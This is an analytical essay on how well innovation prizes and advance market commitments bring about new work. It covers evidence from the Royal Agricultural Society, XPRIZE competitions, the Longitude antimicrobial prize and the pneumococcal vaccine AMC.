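The Society accepted machines that their makers had already patented, so existing work could win. To discourage unoriginal entries, it charged non-members five shillings per entry and refunded the fee if it judged the machine novel, whether or not the machine worked or won. The fee was small compared with the average cash prize, which was nearly £10 among winners whose machines had a known sale price. Brunt and colleagues do not report how many entrants got refunds, which would have helped show how much of the work was new.

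The sheaf-binder, a machine that cut corn and tied it into bundles, shows how a prize could improve existing work. A representative of the Society saw Cyrus McCormick's American model at an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876. The Society offered a gold medal for such a machine at its 1877 show, but the judges withheld it because they thought none of the entries, including McCormick's, worked well enough. McCormick won it the next year with an improved version. The prize cannot have led to the machine's invention, because the Society had already seen one, but it may have led to the improvements.

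### Why the rotation matters

From 1856 to 1872, the Society awarded prizes on a three-year rotation that it had fixed in 1855. The prizes went first to machines for tillage and drainage, then to machines for growing and harvesting crops, and then to machines for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. If the Society had instead chosen categories where inventors were already making rapid progress, patents would have risen in prize years even if the prizes did nothing. Bursts of invention are unlikely to have followed the fixed rotation, so a rise in a category's patents in its prize years is much better evidence that the prizes caused it.

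Brunt and colleagues estimated the number of entries or patents in each category and year with a formula of this kind:

*log of expected number = a × log of prize money announced + b × medals announced + category effect + year effect + category trend*

The category effect accounts for some kinds of machine always attracting more patents than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect every category at once. The trend allows a category to grow or decline over time. The estimate then comes from the difference between a category's prize years and its other years. An extra medal multiplies the expected number of patents by *e* to the power of *b*, which is a 16% rise if *b* is 0.148.

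They also counted patents that inventors had paid £50 to renew after three years. Between a quarter and a third of patents were renewed, so renewal is a rough sign that an invention was valuable.

| Outcome | Years | Prize money doubled | One more medal of any kind | One more gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1839–1939 | +7% | +12% | +53% |
| Entries | 1856–72 | +12% | no clear effect | +144% |
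| Patents | 1839–1939 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Patents | 1853–80 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Patents | 1856–72 | less than +1% | +8% | +16% |
| Renewed patents | 1853–80 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Renewed patents | 1856–72 | no clear effect | +18% | +23% |

The effects on entries are large, but entries are weak evidence of new work because a manufacturer could enter a machine that was already on sale. Patents are better evidence, but the effect on them appears only in the 17 years of rotation. The study's abstract understates this dependence by describing the effect as present "especially" under rotation.

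Bias towards fast-moving topics does not explain this pattern, because it would have inflated the estimates for the other years too, and those are close to zero. Brunt and colleagues suggest that rotation worked better because inventors knew the topics further in advance and had more time to develop their machines. This is plausible, but the result could also be fragile. The rotation years make up more than half of the period from 1853 to 1880, yet the estimated effect of a gold medal on patents over the whole period is slightly negative.

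Small numbers are another reason for caution. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century, and at least five fell outside the rotation years, so the gold medal estimates for 1856–72 depend on at most eleven medals. The patent data cover only ten categories, and the usual methods tend to underestimate margins of error when there are so few groups.

The Society also tended to offer cash and gold medals for the same machines. When Brunt and colleagues controlled for the cash prizes, the effect of a gold medal on patents fell from 16% to 12% but remained statistically significant. The effect on renewed patents fell from 23% to about 15% and became statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on entries in the rotation years fell from 144% to about 11%, also indistinguishable from zero, although it was 89% in a version with different controls.

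### Why small prizes attracted so many entries

The cash prizes were worth only about a third of the price of one winning machine. In 1848, manufacturers told the Society's stewards that even winners did not recover their costs. Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes while holding their average value constant raised entries by 23%. Raising the average value without changing the number of prizes slightly reduced entries.

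In the earlier model of a researcher's decision, this means reputation *R* mattered far more than cash *V*. The typical show had about 100,000 visitors, and a winner could advertise the Society's approval to farmers. A safety funder with respected judges might likewise achieve more with its endorsement than with a bigger cheque. But an endorsement is just as useful to someone who has already finished the research, so it does not favour new work.

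Judging well enough to earn that respect was expensive. In 1878 the trials cost an estimated £2,000 a year, while the Society awarded only about £13,300 in cash prizes over the whole century, at 1871 prices.

### Were inventors moved from other work?

The rise in patents would mean less if inventors had only moved from one kind of machine to another. To test for this, Brunt and colleagues followed people who appeared in the records more than once between 1856 and 1872. Of 705 entrants, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of these switched category. Of 2,053 people who patented farm machinery, 573 did so more than once, and 300 of these switched category.

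They then checked whether these people were more likely to work outside their original category when the Society had announced a prize in the new one. They found no statistically significant evidence of this and concluded that displacement could not explain the rise in patents.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Among the 95 entrants who switched, a gold medal was associated with 1.5 to 2 times the odds of switching, but with so small a sample this could have been chance. The test also leaves out the 72% of patenting inventors who appear only once, and it would miss anyone who gave up work on railway engines to design a plough. The more cautious abstract of the 2012 journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation*, describes the rise as "only partly" explained by redirection.

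Brunt and colleagues also looked separately at inventors who had patented farm machinery but never entered a competition, who made up 92% of everyone who patented farm machinery in the rotation years. They estimated that a gold medal raised these inventors' patents by about 20% and their renewed patents by 36%, at least as much as for inventors overall. If the effect is real, most of it came from people who responded to the announcement of the prizes but never competed. They may have taken the list of prizes as a guide to what farmers wanted, and a funder who counted only entries would have missed them. Alternatively, something else may have raised patents in those years, which would explain why patents rose as much among people who did not compete as among those who did.

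### Were inventions delayed for the prize year?

Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that, under rotation, inventors knew when their category's turn would come and could hold back an invention until then. Very little delay would be enough to produce the results. Suppose a category would normally have 10 patents a year, or 30 over a three-year cycle. If inventors delay just one of the 30, the prize year has 11 patents and the other two years average 9.5. The prize year is then 16% higher, which is close to the estimated effect of a gold medal, even though nobody has invented anything extra. The comparison is rough because few prize years had a gold medal.

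Delaying a patent application was risky, though, because priority depended on the application date and a rival could file first. From 1852 an inventor could also file a provisional description and complete it within six months. These rules probably limited retiming, but nobody has measured how much took place.

Prizes may also have made inventors more willing to patent things they would have invented anyway. A competition brought rivals into the same area, and inventors may have wanted protection from copying. Counting only renewed patents removes some weak inventions but does not solve this problem. Two omissions would instead make the study underestimate the effect of prizes. The researchers found no patent for about four fifths of the entries, and the estimates leave out patents that the prizes prompted in other years.

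Manufacturers at the time thought that prizes led to more invention. In 1855 a group of them objected to the Society's system as "an undue stimulus to competition". They were complaining about newcomers who threatened their business, so they had no reason to flatter the Society. The Society was also dissatisfied with rotation. In 1868 it complained in its journal that improvements might have to wait two years for their turn, and in the 1870s it went back to choosing topics where it saw a need. A later section considers whether a modern funder should still rotate topics in order to measure the effect of its prizes.

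### Khan's criticism

The economic historian Zorina Khan doubts that historical prizes did much for innovation. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, calls the Longitude reward and several other famous examples "potentially misleading case studies". After surveying evidence from Britain, France and the United States, Khan concluded that prize systems had several flaws in design and practice, which might be inherent in any non-market reward.

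Khan's *Prestige and Profit* matched several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, a separate body that offered awards for inventions, with patent records from 1750 to 1850. The Society initially refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent, and those with something valuable to sell typically chose the patent. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted in 2017, the Society eventually called its efforts "futile" and began lobbying for better patent laws.

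One reader replied there that the prizes had attracted intense publicity and were worth having as advertising for science. That may be true but would be very hard to measure. A better reply is that the Society of Arts had an unusually bad rule in prohibiting patents. The Longitude Act had no such ban, and Burton and Nicholas found that chronometer inventors patented often. The Royal Agricultural Society also allowed patents, and 22% of its winning inventions had one, compared with 17% of the losing ones. Its competitions attracted important work too, since 63% of the major agricultural inventions on a list by the economist Jacob Schmookler appear in its records.

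*Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022) takes a position between Khan and the enthusiasts, arguing that prizes are better at promoting refinements than revolutions. McCormick's improved binder and Mayer's revised tables fit this view, but H1 is harder to reconcile with it.

Allowing patents answers Khan's objection but makes it harder for the prize to create new work. An inventor who can keep the patent has a reason to enter a valuable machine, but also had a reason to build it without the prize. Similarly, a safety prize that accepts research also intended for a conference or a company's product will often pay for work that someone else was already willing to reward, though it may lose the best entries if it excludes such research.

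## XPRIZE and other modern technology prizes

Most modern technology prizes also let entrants keep their patents, so some entrants would have done the work anyway. Sponsors seldom find out how many. They more often report a prize's *leverage*, which is the entrants' total spending divided by the prize money.

The best-known example is the Ansari X Prize, which paid $10 million in 2004 for a private spacecraft. Twenty-six teams took part. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) reports that the prize led to more than $100 million of research and development, but that figure comes from the X Prize Foundation, which ran the competition and had an obvious interest in a high number.

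### What leverage measures

The foundation has also given a much lower figure. Its director of media relations put total spending at a little over $60 million, according to Scientific American's *Winner Takes All*. Kudymowa and colleagues list an estimate, which they did not check, that entrants spent 40 times the prize money, which would be $400 million.

The winner's costs help show which of these is believable. Scaled Composites, the aircraft design company that won, spent about $25 million according to Xconomy's *In Google's Moon Race, Teams Face a Reckoning* (2012), and about $30 million according to Kay. If it spent $30 million, the other teams' average spending would be as follows.

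| Estimate of total spending | Leverage | Average for the other 25 teams |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 6 | $1.2 million |
| $100 million | 10 | $2.8 million |
| $400 million | 40 | $14.8 million |

Kay found that only three of the 26 teams made any test flights, and only the winner attempted the flights needed for the prize. It is hard to believe that the others spent nearly $15 million each and flew so little. Either of the two lower figures could be right.

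But even an accurate total would not reveal how much of the spending was additional. For that, a funder would need to know what the teams would have spent anyway:

*additional leverage = (spending with the prize − spending without it) ÷ prize money*

Suppose the teams spent $100 million but had already planned to spend $80 million of it. The leverage is still 10, but the additional leverage is only 2. If they had planned to spend all $100 million, the leverage would still be 10, but the prize would have added no spending.

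Teams' spending is also a cost, so more of it is not always better. In the earlier example based on Wright's model, the $1 million prize has higher leverage than the $550,000 one (0.9 compared with 0.73), but the five extra teams it attracted cost more than they were worth. Khan, quoted by Kudymowa and colleagues, counts the losers' spending as a loss to society. That goes too far, since losers can learn from their work or sell it, but sponsors are also wrong to count all of that spending as a benefit.

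High leverage may even be a sign that some of the work would have been done without a prize. If entrants together spend ten times the prize money, most of them must expect to gain something besides the cash, such as customers or a reputation, and some of those gains might have been reason enough to do the work. But a prize can also create some of these gains. Challenge Works, summarising a journal article by Kay, says the prize money attracted worldwide publicity, and the chance of recognition this gave teams motivated many of them.

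### When SpaceShipOne began

Burt Rutan, who ran Scaled Composites, designed the winning craft, SpaceShipOne. He was already a celebrated aircraft designer, whose Voyager had flown around the world without refuelling in 1986. According to Drew Ex Machina's *The Spaceflights of SpaceShipOne* (2020), Rutan considered ideas for a suborbital spaceplane as early as 1994 and began work on what became SpaceShipOne in April 1996. The foundation announced the prize in May 1996. From these dates alone, a funder would conclude that the prize rewarded existing work.

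But in The Space Review's *Rutan aims for space*, Rutan says that the prize was a driving force when the conceptual work began that April. The foundation had existed since 1994, so Rutan had presumably heard of its plans before the formal announcement. The design also fits the rules closely, since SpaceShipOne could carry three people to 100 kilometres, as the prize required. Rumours of a prize can evidently change what people do before it is formally announced, which makes it harder to use dates to separate work the prize prompted from work already under way.

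Most of the spending came years after the prize opened. Preliminary development started in 1999 and full development in April 2001. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen invested heavily through a joint venture with Scaled Composites, probably around the time full development began. If so, the prize had been open for about five years before anyone funded the expensive part of the project.

Allen cannot have invested for the prize money alone. AVweb's *SpaceShipOne, Ansari X Prize Winner* estimated that the prize would return roughly 40% of an investment of about $25 million, so even an investor certain of winning would have lost about $15 million. Rutan told The Space Review that the project mattered for more than the prize, and compared it to the years between 1908 and 1912, when the number of people who had flown an aeroplane rose from ten to thousands. Scaled Composites later signed a $250 million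 contract to build spacecraft for Virgin Galactic, Richard Branson's space tourism company.

Rutan would probably have built a suborbital craft eventually. The prize seems to have brought the project forward and influenced how many people the craft could carry and how high it could go, which makes SpaceShipOne a mixture of retiming and improvement. Nobody knows how many years the prize saved, but it might have been many, because Rutan needed a wealthy backer, and it is easier to persuade one to fund an entry in a famous competition with a deadline than an idea for a spaceplane.

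### What Kay learned from the space prizes

In *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives*, Kay studied the Ansari prize and two later space competitions, using interviews, questionnaires, documents and visits to teams' workplaces. According to Challenge Works, Kay concluded that the Ansari prize accelerated research already under way. This fits the history of SpaceShipOne.

By contrast, Kay concluded that the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge prompted new research in a narrow area where nobody had been active. In this competition, NASA offered $2 million for rocket-powered vehicles that could take off and land vertically, as they would have to on the Moon.

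Some of the details support this. Twelve small teams competed between 2006 and 2009, and most of them were new to the aerospace industry. Nobody won in the first two years, so the money rolled over, which gave newcomers more time. Masten Space Systems, one of the two winners, spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million. NASA later paid the two winners a total of $475,000 for test flights, so the work had some value to the sponsor after the competition ended.

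However, some work in the area was already under way. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, flew a vertical-landing rocket in November 2006 and must have started on it before NASA announced the challenge in May. The other winner, Armadillo Aerospace, had already competed for the Ansari prize. The first contest also took place only about four months after teams could start preparing, which is very little time to build a rocket from scratch. Kay notes that the rules required a new vehicle but allowed teams to reuse existing components and knowledge.

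The Lunar Lander Challenge therefore probably created new work, though some of it grew out of earlier projects. Armadillo's case suggests that the Ansari prize had a delayed benefit, because the team lost but kept working and later won another prize. A funder who judged the Ansari prize by its winner in 2004 would have missed this benefit.

The third competition, the Google Lunar X Prize, opened in 2007 and offered $20 million to the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition images. Xconomy assumed winning would cost at least $50 million, because SpaceShipOne had cost 2.5 times the Ansari prize. No team won the grand prize. According to Physics Today's *Google Lunar X Prize hopefuls struggle to lift off* (2018), the field had shrunk from 29 teams to five by the end, and none of the five could launch in time.

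The Google Lunar XPRIZE did lead people to start companies. Moon Express began after the competition had opened, The Space Review reported, but one of its co-founders had already been competing with Odyssey Moon, the first team to register. The company also hoped to build a large business beyond the prize, which makes it harder to know whether the prize was the reason it existed.

XPRIZE, as the foundation now calls itself, gives the competition some credit for Intuitive Machines' 2024 Moon landing, the first by a privately built craft. XPRIZE says that former competitors founded the company. The link is plausible, since people can carry skills from one project to the next. But the landing came six years after the competition closed without a winner, and NASA had paid Intuitive Machines to deliver equipment to the Moon. NASA's contract explains the landing more directly than the prize does.

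Kay's study of the Google prize ended long before the prize did. Kudymowa and colleagues, who read part of the dissertation the book is based on, report that Kay thought prizes could produce innovation that would not otherwise have happened, but that the effect depended heavily on who entered and on business conditions. Prizes could also redirect industry projects already under way, which would be displacement if those projects were already useful. Kay found that raising money sometimes distracted teams from the technology. A prize that pays only at the end can therefore lead a team to do less research than it would have done with a grant.

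### How far to trust what teams say

Kay's conclusions depend a good deal on what entrants said, and entrants have reasons both to understate and to overstate the prize's influence. A team looking for investors will want to present its project as a business that would exist without the prize, but it may give the prize more credit when it hopes the sponsor will offer another. Some entrants may not know what they would have done without the prize, especially when asked years later, as with the Ansari prize.

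Documents can correct some of these errors by confirming when a company formed, when it hired engineers and whether it had a design before the announcement. But they rarely record what a team would have done without the prize. According to Kudymowa and colleagues, Kay gave equal weight to information gathered by different methods. For dates, a contract or drawing from the time deserves more weight than a recollection.

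The claim that the Lunar Lander Challenge prompted new work is stronger than a team's word alone, because other people can check whether anyone was building such vehicles before 2006. The claim that the Ansari prize sped up SpaceShipOne is harder to test, because it requires estimating when the craft would have flown without the prize, and even Rutan could only guess.

Kay reports that some prize experts think serious entrants generally have goals beyond the competition and access to their own money. The foundation deliberately set the Ansari purse too low to interest the big aerospace companies, and Kay counts 18 of the 26 teams as coming from outside the field or otherwise unconventional. So the prize attracted outsiders, but an experienced aircraft company with a billionaire's backing won it, which is consistent with the earlier model.

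Almost a decade later, Kay was still cautious, writing in *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems?* (2020) that disagreement over whether to offer large prizes for Covid-19 solutions showed how little anyone knew about when prizes were the right choice.

### Prizes for cars

The Progressive Automotive X Prize, launched in 2008, offered $10 million for safe, practical cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. It attracted 136 vehicles from 111 teams, according to Xconomy's *We Can Get There From Here*, and three teams shared the money in 2010.

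One winner, the E-Tracer, is hard to classify as new or existing work. Its Swiss team won $2.5 million in a category for vehicles in which the passenger sits behind the driver. The E-Tracer was an electric version of an enclosed petrol motorcycle that its makers had already been selling. The electric drive may have been a response to the prize, but much of the vehicle already existed, so the prize at most paid for an improvement.

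Fiona Murray of MIT and colleagues studied this competition's objectives, design and performance, according to MIT News' *Innovation prizes*. They used interviews, surveys and direct observation, and compared what they found with economic theory and policy advice.

Murray and colleagues found that the prize for efficient cars had little in common with the simple contest that economists usually model. Its sponsors wanted better technology, but also public attention, education and credibility for efficient cars. They could not judge the cars by a single number, because a good car had to be safe and cheap to manufacture as well as efficient. Murray and colleagues concluded that a prize could succeed without a winner, and could fail at some of its most important aims even if someone won.

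This is reasonable, but it also gives a sponsor many ways to claim success. If no team builds a better car, the sponsor can point to newspaper coverage. Studying one competition closely can show whether it met each of its aims, but researchers would need a comparison group to learn what the 111 teams would have built without the prize.

One study of another vehicle competition had such a group. In 2005 DARPA, a US defence research agency, offered $2 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a course over rough ground. No vehicle had finished the previous year's course, and Kay reports that all but one of the 2005 entries went further than the best vehicle of 2004. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study by Sigurdson (2021) that compared scientists who took part with similar scientists who did not, using a sample of more than 1,600 people. It measured how much each group changed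 after the competition:

*effect = change among participants − change among similar non-participants*

Over the following ten years, participants worked with 31% more distinct co-authors per year than the comparison suggested they would have otherwise. They were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. This is better evidence than a list of successful alumni, but scientists who chose to enter may already have been planning to expand their work on driverless vehicles. More co-authors do not necessarily mean more or better research. The competition also accounted for only a small part of DARPA's spending on such vehicles, so DARPA's other funding may account for some of the growth.

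### Two recent winners

The ideas behind the winning work in two larger and more recent prizes did not originate with the prizes, although the work can look new because both winners started their companies after the prizes opened.

The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, named after the 1714 reward, opened in 2014 and offered £8 million for a quick, affordable test to help doctors avoid prescribing antibiotics that would not work. Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, won in June 2024 with a test for urinary tract infections that can identify a suitable antibiotic in about 45 minutes.

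Researchers at Uppsala University founded Astrego in 2017. Their method came from a laboratory that filmed single bacteria growing in microscopic channels, originally for basic research on how cells work. By watching which bacteria stopped growing when exposed to an antibiotic, the researchers could get a result much faster than by growing colonies in a dish. They could easily have seen the medical use without a prize. There was also commercial demand for the work, since Sysmex, a large Japanese diagnostics company, bought Astrego before the award. The prize may have encouraged the team to make the test cheap and simple enough for a doctor's surgery, and the award gave it valuable publicity. It is much less likely that the method itself depended on the prize.

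XPRIZE Carbon Removal opened in 2021 with $100 million from Elon Musk's foundation. In April 2025 it gave its $50 million grand prize to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on small farms in India. The rock adds nutrients to the soil and reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater, which keeps the carbon out of the air. Scientists had already proposed speeding up this natural reaction decades earlier, but Mati appears to have started in about 2022, after the prize opened.

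The prize could have been one reason for founding the company, but businesses had also begun to pay for carbon removal, so a new company could hope for customers too. The prize probably had its clearest effect on scale and measurement, since finalists had to show that they could remove 1,000 tonnes in a year. Without that requirement, a young company might have taken longer to reach that amount or measured it less carefully.

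Kudymowa and colleagues report that Khan, while this prize was still running, thought it had drawn attention to carbon emissions at a far higher cost than necessary, and that governments would do better to put a price on emissions. Like the prize, a carbon price would pay for useful work whether or not it was new. But it would reward every tonne removed, whereas XPRIZE paid a large sum to a few teams and left the rest to find other funding.

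### Asking participants in Ideas to Impact

Few sponsors have examined their own prizes as thoroughly as the UK's Department for International Development did with Ideas to Impact. The programme ran from 2014 to 2019 and offered prizes for work on climate adaptation, energy, water and sanitation in poorer countries. It awarded £3.5 million to 79 winners, in amounts from £643 to £400,000, and spent 7% of its budget on evaluation.

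Gould, Brown and Stott (2020), in *Evaluating the Results of Innovation Prizes for Development*, describe the evaluation, in which independent agents visited participants to check their reported results. The evaluators combined the agents' findings with judges' reports, interviews and group discussions. They could not afford to collect their own data from the people the projects were supposed to help.

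Verification protects a sponsor against false claims, but it does not show whether the prize caused the work. An agent who visits a town can confirm that a new sanitation service is running there, but not whether the local authority would have started it without the prize.

Stott and Gould (2020), in *Evaluating the value for money of Ideas to Impact's innovation inducement prizes*, compared prizes with the programme's original expectations and with similar grant-funded projects. For some prizes, including one on reducing water leaks, the evaluators found no suitable project for comparison. Gould and colleagues call the comparisons "relatively crude" on their own, partly because the evaluators developed their criteria only when the evaluation began.

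Gould and colleagues nevertheless think these comparisons helped them understand additionality. The comparisons can also mislead, because a prize looks cheapest when it rewards work that others have already paid for. Suppose a £100,000 prize attracts ten projects that would have gone ahead anyway, while a £500,000 grant programme pays for ten that would not have. The prize appears to cost a fifth as much per project, even though it produced no additional projects.

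Asking participants directly produced more useful evidence. Gould and colleagues found it especially hard to tell what a prize had added when participants had been doing similar work before it opened. Many of these participants readily said they had been planning something similar. Their answers are fairly credible because they gave the prize less credit than they could have, and because the evaluators generally spoke to them after the awards, when they could no longer lose the money by being honest.

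The evaluators concluded that, without the prize, these participants probably would not have done the work as quickly or in the same way. Some adopted new ways of working, and some documented their projects in more detail. So the prizes mostly sped up and improved work that was already planned. Gould and colleagues don't estimate how much time the prizes saved, so it is hard to judge how valuable the speed-up was. The extra documentation could be valuable if other organisations used it to copy a project, but some of it may have been useful only to the judges.

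## Promises to buy a product that does not yet exist

A prize can go to an entry that meets every rule but that nobody uses. Partly to avoid this, the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster, who wanted new vaccines for poor countries, proposed the advance market commitment (AMC) in 2004. An AMC pays for each unit of a product only after a customer orders it. It can therefore pay for factories as well as inventions, so it may make a difference even when the research is already finished.

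### How an AMC works

A vaccine company has to pay for research, trials and a factory before it sells a single dose. Once it has spent that money, it is better off accepting any price above its production costs than selling nothing, and buyers can use this to bargain the price down. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, showed that without an AMC a sole supplier adds capacity only up to the point where

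*value of one more dose to the buyer = production cost + (capacity cost ÷ supplier's share of the gains from trade)*

If a dose costs $2 to produce and $1 in factory capacity, every dose the buyer values at more than $3 is worth making. But a supplier that keeps only half the gains from trade will build capacity only for doses the buyer values at $4 or more.

To set up an AMC, donors specify what the vaccine must do, such as which strains of a disease it must cover. They put a fixed sum into a fund and promise to top up the price of each qualifying dose until the fund runs out. In return, the supplier agrees to keep selling afterwards at or below a low "tail price". The country receiving the vaccine usually pays a small share of the price, so a company earns nothing from a vaccine that meets the specification but no government wants.

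The promise has to bind the donors. If they could spend the fund on something else once the factory was built, they could bargain as hard as if they had made no promise. Kremer and colleagues show that in this case the basic design gives the supplier no reason to invest. They suggest locking the money in a single-purpose account, or letting the supplier sue if the donors try to move it.

### A supplier's revenue with and without an AMC

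The first AMC, for pneumococcal vaccines, offered ten-year contracts with a maximum tail price of $3.50 a dose (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). Donors expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to supply 30 million a year secured 30/200 of the $1.5 billion fund, or $225 million. The company received this as an extra $3.50 on each of its first 64 million doses, approximately.

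The costs below are invented, as is the price without an AMC. The example also ignores interest.

| Over ten years, 300 million doses | Without an AMC | With an AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Price after bargaining | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| Sales at that price | $750 million | $1,050 million |
| Top-up from the fund | none | $225 million |
| Total revenue | $750 million | $1,275 million |
| Production, at $2 a dose | $600 million | $600 million |
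| Factory | $300 million | $300 million |
| Profit | −$150 million | $375 million |

The company does not build the factory without the AMC. The top-up covers three quarters of the factory's cost, so the company would still make $75 million if buyers later forced the price down to $2.50. The company also receives the top-up early, in a little over two years of sales.

The company's share of the fund depends on how much it promises to supply, so halving the promised supply also halves the top-up. If donors instead paid a sole supplier $3.50 on each of its first 64 million doses, whatever the size of its factory, a supplier with a factory half as big would collect the same $225 million, but over four years. Kremer and colleagues found that if the fund earns interest in the meantime, this kind of top-up gives a sole supplier no reason to build more capacity.

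None of this shows that a real factory would not have been built anyway. If the company had already planned the factory to serve richer countries, and could profitably sell its spare doses to poor ones, the $225 million would add nothing.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in 2007. The AMC opened in 2009 under Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

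Kremer and Glennerster had designed AMCs for diseases such as malaria, which had no good vaccine. But a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and vaccines covering the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) therefore thinks donors chose the wrong disease. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that high prices kept the vaccine from poor countries, and that the AMC gave companies little reason to speed up research they had already begun. Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers until December 2019, received 82% of the money.

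MSF campaigns for cheaper medicines, but Gavi's own evaluators reached the same conclusion about the research. Gavi's final evaluation, *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), found no evidence that the AMC sped up the development of new vaccines, and the manufacturers interviewed did not say that it had. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived in 2020, five years later than planned. It is hard to credit even that vaccine to the AMC, because Serum also received substantial grants.

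The companies did improve the product. Pfizer and GSK each developed a four-dose vial, which made it easier to expand supply and reduced the cost per dose. The vials required new formulations and clinical studies, and the evaluators credit the AMC with encouraging this work.

Defenders of the AMC mostly argue that it bought factory capacity and earlier supply. The evaluators report that supply to Gavi's 73 countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. Kremer and colleagues put it slightly higher, at more than 160 million a year by 2016. By 2018, nearly half of young children in these countries were receiving all their doses, a higher rate than in the rest of the world.

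But the evaluators also found that Pfizer and GSK had at least partly planned their investments in capacity, about $500 million in total, before the AMC began. Donors paid the two companies about $1.24 billion in top-ups. Even if the AMC prompted all of the investment, donors paid roughly $2.50 for each dollar invested.

That ratio is a little unfair, because the top-ups also secured a low price. Gavi paid $3.50 a dose at first and $2.90 by 2020, when lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 and the US government $137. But MSF points out that the companies received $7.00 a dose for about the first fifth of the supply, and thinks less would have been enough.

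Kremer and colleagues reply that if donors offer too little, companies may refuse and children go without the vaccine. They calculate that for a donor who could otherwise buy a year of healthy life for $500, offering $2 instead of $3.50 would have been better only if the risk of refusal was below 5.4%. If a year of healthy life cost $150 elsewhere, the donor could have accepted a risk of up to 25%. They concede that at least one company would probably have taken less than $3.50, since both companies kept supplying at $2.90.

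The AMC did not prevent shortages either. MSF reports a shortfall of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF blames demand forecasts that were too low. Gavi's evaluators, however, describe the forecasts as persistently too high, leaving manufacturers with the cost of unsold stock. Both may be right about different years. A donor who promises to top up the price of a set quantity has to guess demand years in advance, and guessing too high or too low is harmful.

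### The comparison with rotavirus

To estimate what the AMC added, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide. Gavi countries caught up with the world almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They then converted the gap into children:

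*extra children immunised = sum over years of (pneumococcal ratio − rotavirus ratio) × worldwide pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries*

This gives 67 million children and more than 12 million years of healthy life.

Two vaccines can spread at different speeds for many reasons, though. An earlier evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, lists other help that the pneumococcal vaccine received, including a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO) before the AMC began. The final evaluators thought demand might have been high even without the AMC, because the disease kills so many children, and found that few national officials knew much about the AMC. They also found that countries had introduced the pneumococcal vaccine faster than the rotavirus vaccine and two others, but they called the comparisons imperfect. Another weakness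 of the ratio is that it rises when richer countries are slow to adopt a vaccine.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design the AMC, so they had some interest in its success, but they acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual". They also argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that the AMC was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped up adoption.

Their figures allow a rough check of that argument. The extra doses would cost about $900 million, at $3.50 each plus the $1 that Kremer and colleagues assume for delivery. If the AMC caused the whole gap with rotavirus, donors paid about $200 for each year of healthy life. The AMC needed to cause only about 8% of the gap to meet the WHO's standard for a highly cost-effective programme, which was $1,638 per healthy year in these countries. For a donor who could buy a healthy year elsewhere for $500, it needed to cause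 about 29%. The argument is therefore strong by the WHO's standard, but much weaker for a donor with good alternatives.

### Close and distant targets

MSF and the AMC's defenders are partly judging the AMC by different standards. Kremer and colleagues call a product technologically close when most of the research is done and the main remaining cost is production capacity, and technologically distant when somebody still has to invent it.

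When a product is already nearly developed, the research would happen anyway, so paying for it adds nothing. The AMC adds only the extra supply it brings about and the value of getting supply sooner. To measure this, an evaluator would want to know how large a factory the companies would have built without the AMC, and when. The pneumococcal AMC probably did fairly well on this measure, though nobody knows how much of the $500 million in new capacity it caused.

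An AMC for a distant product would add the product itself, or its earlier arrival, minus whatever the same researchers would otherwise have produced. No AMC has been tested on a distant vaccine. Such an AMC would have to offer more money per dose, because sales must cover the cost of the research as well as the factory. Sharing the fund among several suppliers, as the pneumococcal AMC did, helps keep prices down but reduces the reward for the first supplier to develop the vaccine.

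Donors also find it harder to specify a product that does not yet exist. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that meets its specification but arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. If countries pay part of the price, they can decline to order the vaccine, and the fund keeps its money.

Distant targets may offer larger benefits, but there are political reasons to choose close ones. Kremer and colleagues point out that a company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby for an AMC, and may try to get the specification written around its own approach. Politicians also prefer results while they are still in office. People with nearly finished work therefore have an advantage when donors choose the target, before any supplier has signed a contract.

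### Frontier's carbon removal purchases

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, has applied the idea to technologies for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air, most of which were at an early stage. It began in 2022 with $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced the money that brought the total to $1.8 billion.

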